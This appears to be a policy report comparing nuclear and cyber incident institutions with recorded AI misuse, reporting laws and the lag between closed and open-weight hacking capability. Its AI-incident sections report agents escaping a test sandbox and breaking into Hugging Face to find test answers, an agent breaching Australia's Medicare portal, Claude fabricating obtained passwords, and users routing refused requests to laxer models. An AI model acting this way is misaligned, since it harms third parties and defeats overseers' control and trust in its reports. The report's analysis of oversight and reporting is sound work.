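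Figures from the American centre suggest that the two sides rarely used it for cyber incidents. From 2017 to 2022 the centre exchanged nearly 12,900 notices under New START but only 26 cyber notices, including those exchanged with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a body of more than fifty states. New START listed the events that each side had to report. A government could usually choose not to report a cyber incident, and had to consider what a report would reveal.

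In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither the United States nor China would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets to help its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying. The threat of US sanctions behind it was unusually clear, because Washington had been preparing them against Chinese companies in the weeks before Xi's visit.

FireEye, an American security firm, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups it linked to China had fallen steeply. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them. Either could have reduced the break-ins, and some hackers may also have become better at hiding. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National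 Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

The most generous plausible reading is that the understanding gave Xi a reason to restrain hackers he already wanted under control, and that it lost its effect as trade relations worsened. A sceptic would say that China moved the hacking from soldiers to more careful intelligence officers and contractors. Both accounts fit the fall in hacking and its later return, so we can't tell from this case how much the promise itself achieved.

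A less famous part of the 2015 understanding comes closer to what governments would need to do after an attack on a hospital. Each government agreed to respond in good time to requests for help with malicious activity coming from its territory, and to cooperate in investigating crimes and collecting electronic evidence, as far as its laws allowed. The two sides also planned a hotline for requests that stalled. Ministers met about this several times from December 2015, but the talks lapsed after 2017. Washington and Beijing therefore have a model for a duty to investigate, which their AI texts lack. Its main flaw is the exception for national law, which lets a reluctant government refuse a request without breaking its commitment.

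### Ransomware gangs and the Russian safe haven

Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. A ransomware gang can operate there fairly safely if it avoids Russian targets, and gangs have often designed their software to spare computers that use the Russian language. The Russian government benefits somewhat from the harm these gangs do abroad without having to give them orders, and it can put pressure on them when that is useful.

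In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days. DarkSide said it wanted money and had not meant to create problems for society. A month later Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he said hackers must leave alone, and the two governments agreed to hold expert talks. In July another gang, REvil, reached as many as 1,500 businesses through a software company called Kaseya, and Biden telephoned Putin to demand action.

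In January 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, said it had searched 25 addresses and detained 14 suspected members of REvil at the request of the United States. An American official said that one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack. For a few weeks, the arrests seemed to prove that a government could close a safe haven for criminals when it chose to. But Russian troops were already massing on Ukraine's border, and critics suspected that Putin was showing Washington what it would lose in a confrontation.

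Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and a Russian official said in April that the White House had closed the channel. Russia continued the prosecutions without American help but narrowed the charges to stolen payment cards and malicious software. In 2024 a military court sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in prison. In 2025 another court sentenced four more to five years but released them for time already served. Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who took part in the Kaseya attack, when he crossed the border into Poland. Poland extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to more than 13 years.

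The comparison isn't entirely fair, because American prosecutors had better evidence against Vasinskyi. It still suggests that agreements with the countries gang members visit lead to punishment more reliably than a deal with the state that shelters them. The sheltering state may arrest a dozen people in a morning, but it can stop cooperating the next month. Agreements with the countries they visit reach fewer people but are less likely to collapse in a crisis.

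In October 2021 the United States brought more than thirty governments together in the International Counter Ransomware Initiative. It did not invite Russia. The members share information about attacks, trace payments and help one another recover, and in 2023 they declared that national government bodies should not pay ransoms. By 2024 the Initiative had 68 members. It cannot arrest anyone in Russia, but it doesn't need Russia's agreement to act, so a breakdown in relations with Russia did not stop its meetings.

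### North Korea

Reciprocity does even less to restrain a government that gets part of its income from theft. In 2016 North Korean hackers tried to steal almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got $81 million. UN investigators linked North Korea to 58 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency firms between 2017 and 2023, worth around $3 billion, and said the proceeds helped pay for its nuclear programme. In February 2025, according to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit.

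Sanctions had already cut North Korea off from most legitimate trade, so threatening to end cooperation with it would have had almost no effect. In Stedman's terms, North Korea looks like a greedy spoiler, whose aims grow when the risks are low. Other countries still have some influence over its helpers, because the thieves need people to turn stolen cryptocurrency into usable money, and governments can freeze those people's bank accounts. In 2020, for example, the United States charged two Chinese citizens with laundering more than $100 million of stolen cryptocurrency.

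China and Russia could do far more about North Korea's thefts than the United States can, since much of North Korea's contact with the world passes through them. But in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had been counting the thefts, and China abstained. Later that year the United States and ten other countries set up a replacement outside the UN, without China or Russia. The great powers had cooperated to provide the sanctions and the investigators, and when that cooperation broke down, North Korea got some relief without having to do anything.

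### How much credit an agreement deserves

Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, but it is hard to tell whether the agreements are the reason. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who admire the risk reduction centres, acknowledge a similar difficulty in that there is little public evidence to show whether the centres prevented an accidental nuclear exchange.

Years without a nuclear terrorist attack may be only weak evidence that an agreement works. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 2% a year without an effective agreement and 1% with one. Twenty years would then pass without an attack 67% of the time if the agreement were useless and 82% of the time if it worked. After twenty such years, someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should be only 55% sure that the agreement works. For a programme that guards uranium, evaluators can at least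 count the sites it has secured. They can also count the messages sent over a hotline, but most of those would have been sent anyway.

Ransomware attacks are common enough to count, but it is hard to tell why the numbers change. Ransom payments identified by Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, fell sharply in 2022 and then passed a billion dollars in 2023. The REvil arrests came at the start of 2022, but the war in Ukraine also split gangs with Russian and Ukrainian members, sanctions made some payments legally risky, and more victims had backups. If the arrests caused the fall, there must also be some reason their effect wore off within a year.

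### What carries over to AI

The lessons about communication apply best to AI. Two hostile governments can keep a line open for decades if they staff it, test it and use it for routine messages. The line works better with a list of events that each side must report, as the gap between the New START and cyber figures suggests. It also has to reach someone who can stop a retaliation. These lessons apply whether a missile or a piece of software caused the alarm. Unlike a nuclear explosion, however, an AI incident may leave officials unsure for days whether anything reportable has happened.

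Removing dangerous material works less well for AI models than it did for the uranium in Kazakhstan, because models can be copied. A government that deletes a stolen model cannot know how many copies remain. The same problem arose with the Khan network. Investigators found digital weapon designs on computers belonging to some of its Swiss members, and the Swiss government destroyed files it had seized, but nobody could be sure who else had copies.

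In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a hacking tool that security researchers traced to the US National Security Agency. Within a month North Korean hackers had built it into WannaCry, ransomware that spread to about 150 countries and made some British hospitals turn away patients. An agreement between great powers to guard such tools could have helped prevent the leak, but it would have done almost nothing once the tool was public.

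Software can be copied freely, which helps defenders as well as attackers. Nuclear defences can't be distributed this way. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw WannaCry used in March 2017, two months before the attack, and any hospital that installed it promptly was safe from that route of attack. However, many hospitals had not installed it.

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to fissile material, and inspectors can count them. Guarding a model's weights also resembles guarding uranium, but only until someone first steals or releases them, after which the Nunn–Lugar programme offers little guidance.

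Rules like those in Resolution 1540 would partly work for AI. A similar resolution could require every country to punish people who give dangerous models to terrorists. But customs officers who can look for centrifuge parts would struggle to spot a model sent across a border as ordinary internet traffic. Dangerous models are also harder to identify than nuclear weapons, because a model that can find flaws in hospital software may be the same one the hospital uses to fix them. Several analysts still want to copy these nuclear institutions for AI.

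Safe havens pose much the same problem with AI as without it. A government that tolerates a criminal gang can arrest its members in exchange for favours and later stop, so a defence that depends on that government's help will fail when relations are worst.

The cases compare as follows.

| Case | Function served | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Clarify | Explained American fleet movements in 1967 | Both governments feared an accidental war |
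| Accidents agreement, 1971, and understanding, 1985 | Clarify | Created duties to report, including on unknown users | Named the events to report |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Clarify | Reassured Russia in 2001; still working after 2022 | Routine use by permanent staff |
| Nunn–Lugar programme, 1991 | Deny | Deactivated 7,616 warheads and secured storage sites | Owners wanted help and the United States paid |
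| Khan network | None in time | Sold centrifuge technology to three states | Private suppliers got past national export controls |
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | Deny | Bound every state to pass laws; uneven effect | No inspections or penalties |
| Global Initiative, 2006 | Deny and absorb | Trained about ninety members; paused in 2022 | Depended on its American and Russian chairs |
| US–Russian cyber line, 2013 | Clarify | Few messages; no evident effect on election interference | The interference was deliberate |
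| US–China understanding, 2015 | Deter | Disputed fall in commercial theft, then a return | Threat of sanctions, then worsening relations |
| Biden–Putin contacts, 2021–22 | Punish | 14 arrests, then light sentences | Russia could withdraw its help |
| Counter Ransomware Initiative, 2021 | Punish and absorb | Grew to 68 members; attacks continued | Needs no Russian consent but cannot reach into Russia |
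| North Korean theft | Deter, without success | Billions of dollars stolen | Little legitimate trade left to lose |

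## What recorded AI attacks and incidents show

A government can use an incident channel only once it knows about an incident. In most recorded AI cases, a company knew first and governments found out days or months later. How much a channel between Washington and Beijing could have helped depends mainly on who was behind the attack.

### Spies, extortionists and job fraud

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude models to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including financial institutions and chemical manufacturers, and a handful of successful intrusions. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude also made things up, at times claiming to have obtained passwords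 that did not work. Over the next ten days Anthropic closed accounts, warned victims and shared its findings with the authorities. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers had worked unnoticed.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. If the attribution was right, an American official who raised the case over an incident channel would have been accusing the Chinese government itself, and should have expected a denial. A joint risk assessment might have backfired by giving the spies useful test results. If China had publicly promised to leave certain targets alone, Washington could have held Beijing to that promise, but governments rarely publish limits on their own spying.

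The attribution is hard to check. The company expressed "high confidence" in it, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but its 13-page public report gives no evidence connecting the accounts to the Chinese state. The omission may be justified, since explaining what gave the attackers away would help them hide next time, but Beijing has no reason to accept a finding it can't examine.

AI is also removing some of the clues investigators rely on. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an attack, because individuals can now run campaigns that needed a skilled team a year earlier. One group in the report targeted roughly fifty organisations, including foreign governments, and collected material that matched the priorities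 of a state intelligence service. Its members probably lived in Changsha, China, and two were undergraduates.

Anthropic found that the Changsha group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. Telling Beijing about the group might therefore have led to arrests, because the police would have been protecting Chinese companies. But in an American victim's server logs, these students and GTG-1002 could look much the same.

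The report's main criminal case concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and claimed they could control the car chargers an energy company had installed in its customers' homes. Starting with one stolen credential, they gained full control of another victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says it worked with governments and victims but gives no dates, and it is unclear whether Anthropic or a victim noticed first.

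These attackers also stole their victims' access to AI services and used it to attack others, in one case for about three weeks. An investigator who asked the AI company whose account was responsible would have been given the name of an earlier victim. If that victim was a firm in a rival country, the attack would have appeared to come from that country, even though the thief had not intended this. The affiliates' own activities had no reported link to China, so ordinary police cooperation would have been more useful than contacting the Chinese government.

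A government knew about North Korea's job fraud before the AI developer did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) includes the scheme among its cases, but ITPro's *Anthropic admits hackers have weaponized its tools* says that it began before the adoption of large language models and that the FBI had already reported it. AI widened the pool of recruits. North Korea used to spend years training people for remote technical work, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), but operatives who could not write basic code or professional English were now passing interviews and keeping the jobs. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the authorities.

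A 2022 US government advisory said that most of North Korea's overseas IT workers were in China and Russia. Beijing could therefore act against many of them. An incident channel could carry a request to do so, but China has had years to respond to the public accusations, and another message would probably not persuade it to act.

### Terrorists and armed groups

The known terrorist uses of AI are minor. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, an attack that the FBI called terrorism. According to a federal complaint filed the next month, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. That kind of information was available long before chatbots, so AI may have saved him time without giving him a new ability.

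Anthropic's 2026 list of the actors it disrupted includes spies, criminals, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals, but no terrorist group. In the nearest case, a unit in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three weapons projects, including a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). Claude's safeguards blocked only some of the unit's requests. The unit test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic found no evidence that it had produced a working weapon.

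The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen, and the United States lists it as a terrorist organisation. However, unwire.hk does not say who the unit works for. A group that governs territory and builds missiles is also more like a small state than a hidden cell. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* also reports the Yemeni connection, but relies on the same company report, so it does not confirm the connection independently.

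Closing an account does not always stop its user. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists covert access to American models. Some of the virologists used it for work on making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic says they were working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. It banned the accounts and notified governments and other AI companies. The operator was back within days, and the platform sent a more permissive competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. According to unwire.hk, a consultant in Mali built a phone surveillance system with Claude's help but ran it on a local model, so the ban on his account did not affect the system.

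The virologists' platform shows how a joint risk assessment could help. If two governments compared which dangerous requests their companies' models refuse, they could find the model that users turn to after the others refuse them. They would still need to persuade its developer to block those requests, and they could do little about a model already running on someone's own machines.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

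In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safeguards used on its public models and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly to find answers to the test. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to reports by OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

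Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, stopped it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff linked the alarm to the break-in the next day, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

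By late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident, but gave no date.

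If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington could truthfully have told Beijing until 20 July only that it did not know who was responsible, because OpenAI did not know either. Beijing might well have suspected an American intelligence agency. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, told KQED that if a foreign state had done what these agents did, "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". After 20 July a channel to Beijing would have been valuable, because the United States could have used it to explain the accident and begin supplying evidence. The full technical reports came out five weeks later, which is slow for a crisis.

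Comparing safety practices might have prevented the attack. OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates, with hindsight, that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. American and Chinese officials could ask laboratories whether they monitor their riskiest tests, and this would reveal little about how to attack anyone.

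An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in the United States). The agent read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, according to emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

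OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, up to 54 days later. The company found it during a wider review of agent activity, which it began partly because of the Hugging Face incident, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. Without the July attack, the June breach might never have been found. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's own systems had also missed the breach, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered an inquiry into why.

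The company then took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Canberra. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email of 10 September went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email, which brings the total to 92 days.

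Reporting deadlines alone would have shortened this delay only modestly. The table assumes that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and then used all the time each rule allowed.

| Rule | Notice to the government | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 83 |
| Report within 15 days of discovery | 27 August | 69 |
| Report within 72 hours of discovery | 15 August | 57 |
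| Discover within a week, then report within 72 hours | 29 June | 10 |

Better monitoring would have saved far more time than a stricter reporting deadline, because a company can't report an incident until it knows what happened. A hotline that works in minutes would have saved even less time than the stricter deadline. Australia is also outside the US–China arrangement, so the US would have had to tell it separately.

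The delay would be more dangerous between rivals. Suppose a Chinese laboratory's AI agent had entered an American health agency's systems and the agency had noticed at once. Washington asks Beijing, which asks its companies. None of them knows about the intrusion, so Beijing denies any Chinese involvement. Nearly two months later, the laboratory finds the agent's records, and Beijing's honest denial now looks like a lie. A careful official would say only that no company had reported such an incident so far, but a government under suspicion may want to issue a firmer denial.

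The cases compare as follows.

| Case | Who knew first | Delay before a government knew | Incident channel | Joint risk assessment | Transparency measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage, 2025 | Anthropic | Up to about ten days after detection | An accusation and probably a denial | Might have helped the spies | At best, a standard to hold Beijing to |
| Extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Not published | Not published | No help | Little | None |
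| North Korean job fraud | FBI | None | Could carry a request for arrests | Little | None |
| Weapons work in northern Yemen | Anthropic | Not published | Could carry a shared warning | Could compare which models refuse such work | None |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | OpenAI saw early signs; Hugging Face saw the attack | Not published | No answer before 20 July, then an explanation | Might have exposed poor monitoring | Known test safeguards would make an accident easier to believe |
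| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI | At least 29 days after OpenAI knew | No help to Australia | Might have exposed poor monitoring | Little without earlier discovery |

### What companies see and choose to publish

Most of these accounts come from the company whose model the attackers used. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable ones, not typical misuse, so they can't show how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude. No developer monitors an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computers, so the absence of terrorist groups from Anthropic's list is weak evidence that they are not using AI.

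Companies have commercial reasons to publish some things and leave out others. Anthropic's report on misuse also accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face attack, and they produced a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out most of the early warnings.

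When KQED reported on the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed a model escaping its test environment. The others may have had no such incident, failed to notice one or chosen not to disclose it. In September, OpenAI revealed six more instances of agents misbehaving, ITPro reports. If a channel for reporting incidents depended on voluntary disclosure, the most candid companies would make their country look the most dangerous.

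### Companies' duties to report

Paul Triolo expected that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website would be a likely reason for Washington and Beijing to notify each other. Laws in both countries mostly require companies to report only much more serious events, so a government that promised to pass on every such break-in might not be told about any.

In the United States, duties aimed specifically at AI developers come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than a billion dollars of damage. The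 fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but Arnold and Llerena argue that the exclusion may not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill and was not designed to make the agents deceive OpenAI. Their reading fits the law's wording better. But they doubt that OpenAI had to report the attack, because it is hard to show that an attack with limited damage materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach, which injured nobody and exposed no patient records, would have been even harder to bring under the law.

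| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same category of incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| European Union, AI Act (since August 2025) | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
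| China, cybersecurity incident rules (since November 2025) | Larger network incidents, for example a leak of over a million people's data | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| China, generative AI rules (since August 2023) | Users' illegal activity that a provider discovers | None stated |

The European code comes closest to covering an agent that breaks out of a test. Once a company learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. In the Hugging Face case, a report would have been due by 25 July, if the code applies to a research model that was never on sale. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duty in August 2026. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act lets European authorities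 share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so the US government might learn about an American company's accident from European authorities.

China's deadlines are the shortest, but its incident rules mainly concern harm to the networks that an operator runs. A Chinese hospital under attack would have to report within hours, but a Chinese laboratory whose agent had read some files on an American server might not have to report it under these rules, because the damage was abroad and far below the thresholds. The generative AI rules require providers to report users who break the law, which would cover some criminals, but they are poorly suited to an agent that breaks in during a laboratory's own test, because there is no customer to report.

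Even a report that a company must file may not reach the officials who run a channel between governments. Under SB 53, California "may transmit" incident reports to the federal government, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, but does not have to. A report from a company in San Francisco would have to pass through state and federal officials before it reached Beijing, and either group could lawfully stop it.

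## Measurements of how fast dangerous AI capability spreads

An agreement between two great powers to guard a dangerous capability is much less useful once others have it too, as the earlier calculation about leaks showed. An open-weight release can spread a capability in an afternoon from a handful of holders to anyone with enough hardware. The key measurement for denial is therefore the number of months between the first closed model that can do something dangerous and the first open-weight model that can do the same.

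For now, the United States and China are well placed to influence how fast dangerous AI capability spreads. American companies make the leading closed models, and Chinese companies such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot make the open-weight models that come closest to them. A gang in a third country mostly depends on models from one group or the other.

### The lag between closed and open-weight models

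Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an estimate in May 2026 of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general capability, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months.

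Edwards and Emberson used a lenient rule for deciding when an open-weight model had caught up with a closed one. Because test scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from resampled results and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required its central score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grew to six months. The real gap may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

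The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured hacking ability separately in July because a model can be good at mathematics and bad at breaking into networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models four to seven months behind the best closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, some suitable for a technically minded beginner and others for someone with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

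AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a long attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best when it was new, so the seven-month figure understates how far V4-Pro lags behind the best models. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the 70 tasks because it has only a few simulated networks.

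The lag on hacking has narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months for most of the year. The overall lag measured by Epoch AI grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in 2026. Both comparisons include so few leading models that one strong release can change the result. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

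In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

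Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could independently build complete exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Mythos Preview had become the first model to build sophisticated exploits about five months before the paper was written. Fasano and colleagues published their work through Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if customers think open ones are dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

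Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index that covers only hacking, and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The research firm Lyptus estimated the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In December, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited AISI's figure of four to six months, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

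| Source of the estimate | Ability compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI | 70 separate hacking tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 for GLM-5.2, more for V4-Pro |
| Lyptus | Hacking tasks, timed against human experts | 5.7 |
| Fasano and colleagues | Building complete exploits | About 5 |
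| Barry | Hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| NCSC, citing AISI | Hacking | 4 to 6 |

Defenders can have better tools than attackers even when open-weight models lag closed ones by only a few months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scores 51 on a general index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had reached 60 when GLM-5.2 came out. A hospital whose security firm uses the best closed model can stay ahead of a gang with an open-weight one, but it still has to withstand whatever the gang's model can already do.

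### What the models can do to a network

AISI's main simulated attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, after the first version had failed every time.

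Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, soon finished the 32 steps too. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together in July, it succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average (CAISI, 2026). The difference between one success and three could easily be luck, so the average number of steps is more informative. By that measure, Kimi K3 falls between GLM-5.2, which reached step 11, and the first Mythos Preview.

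A low success rate is less of an obstacle to a gang that can attack many networks. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give the gang about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that each network is as easy to attack as the simulated one, which had no defenders watching it, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted attack route. The models also started with access to the network, whereas a real attacker would first have to get in or buy access from a specialist broker.

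Kimi K3 was much weaker on harder problems. The two institutes asked it to exploit 41 real flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model kept long attacks on track far better than GLM-5.2 but had no verified success on the hardest set of tests. An attacker with this model in late July could have threatened a neglected network but would probably have struggled against well-maintained software.

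The best closed models had improved further by the end of the year. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, presumably for a faster run.

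Even this test was easier than attacking a well-run company. No people or AI systems responded to the intrusion, a Windows security feature was off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected machines more directly than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. Haigh said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Hospital networks may well be among them, given how many hospitals had failed to install a two-month-old patch when WannaCry arrived.

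### Biology

Turning advice into an attack is harder in biology, because somebody has to do the laboratory work by hand. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial therefore showed no sign that AI helped beginners finish the sequence. But with only nine successes in total, it can't rule out that AI doubles or halves a beginner's chances. The models are also more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with models from 2026.

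Tests that involve no laboratory work have more worrying results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions (scoring up to 60% higher), writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. It adds that models can increasingly support someone in real time during laboratory work. These results can be consistent with those from laboratory tests, because a beginner who receives excellent instructions may still contaminate the sample, and may not notice what went wrong well enough to ask about it.

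A trained biologist can do more with good advice than a novice can. The virologists who used a covert platform to reach American models in 2026 already had the manual skills that most of the novices in the trial lacked. So the near-term danger in biology probably comes more from skilled people whom AI makes faster than from novices.

AISI says its estimate of the lag in cyber capability does not apply to other fields, and none of the estimates in the table above covers biology. If a closed model began to help novices in the laboratory, an open-weight model might match it within months, going by Epoch AI's general figure. Attackers would still need materials and equipment, which governments and suppliers can control.

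### What slows the spread

Computing costs hold back very few criminals. Using the companies' advertised prices, AISI calculated that a full run of its network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Ten attempts with Opus would cost about $850. The suspected extortion network in the Ukrainian case took an average of more than a million dollars from each company that paid.

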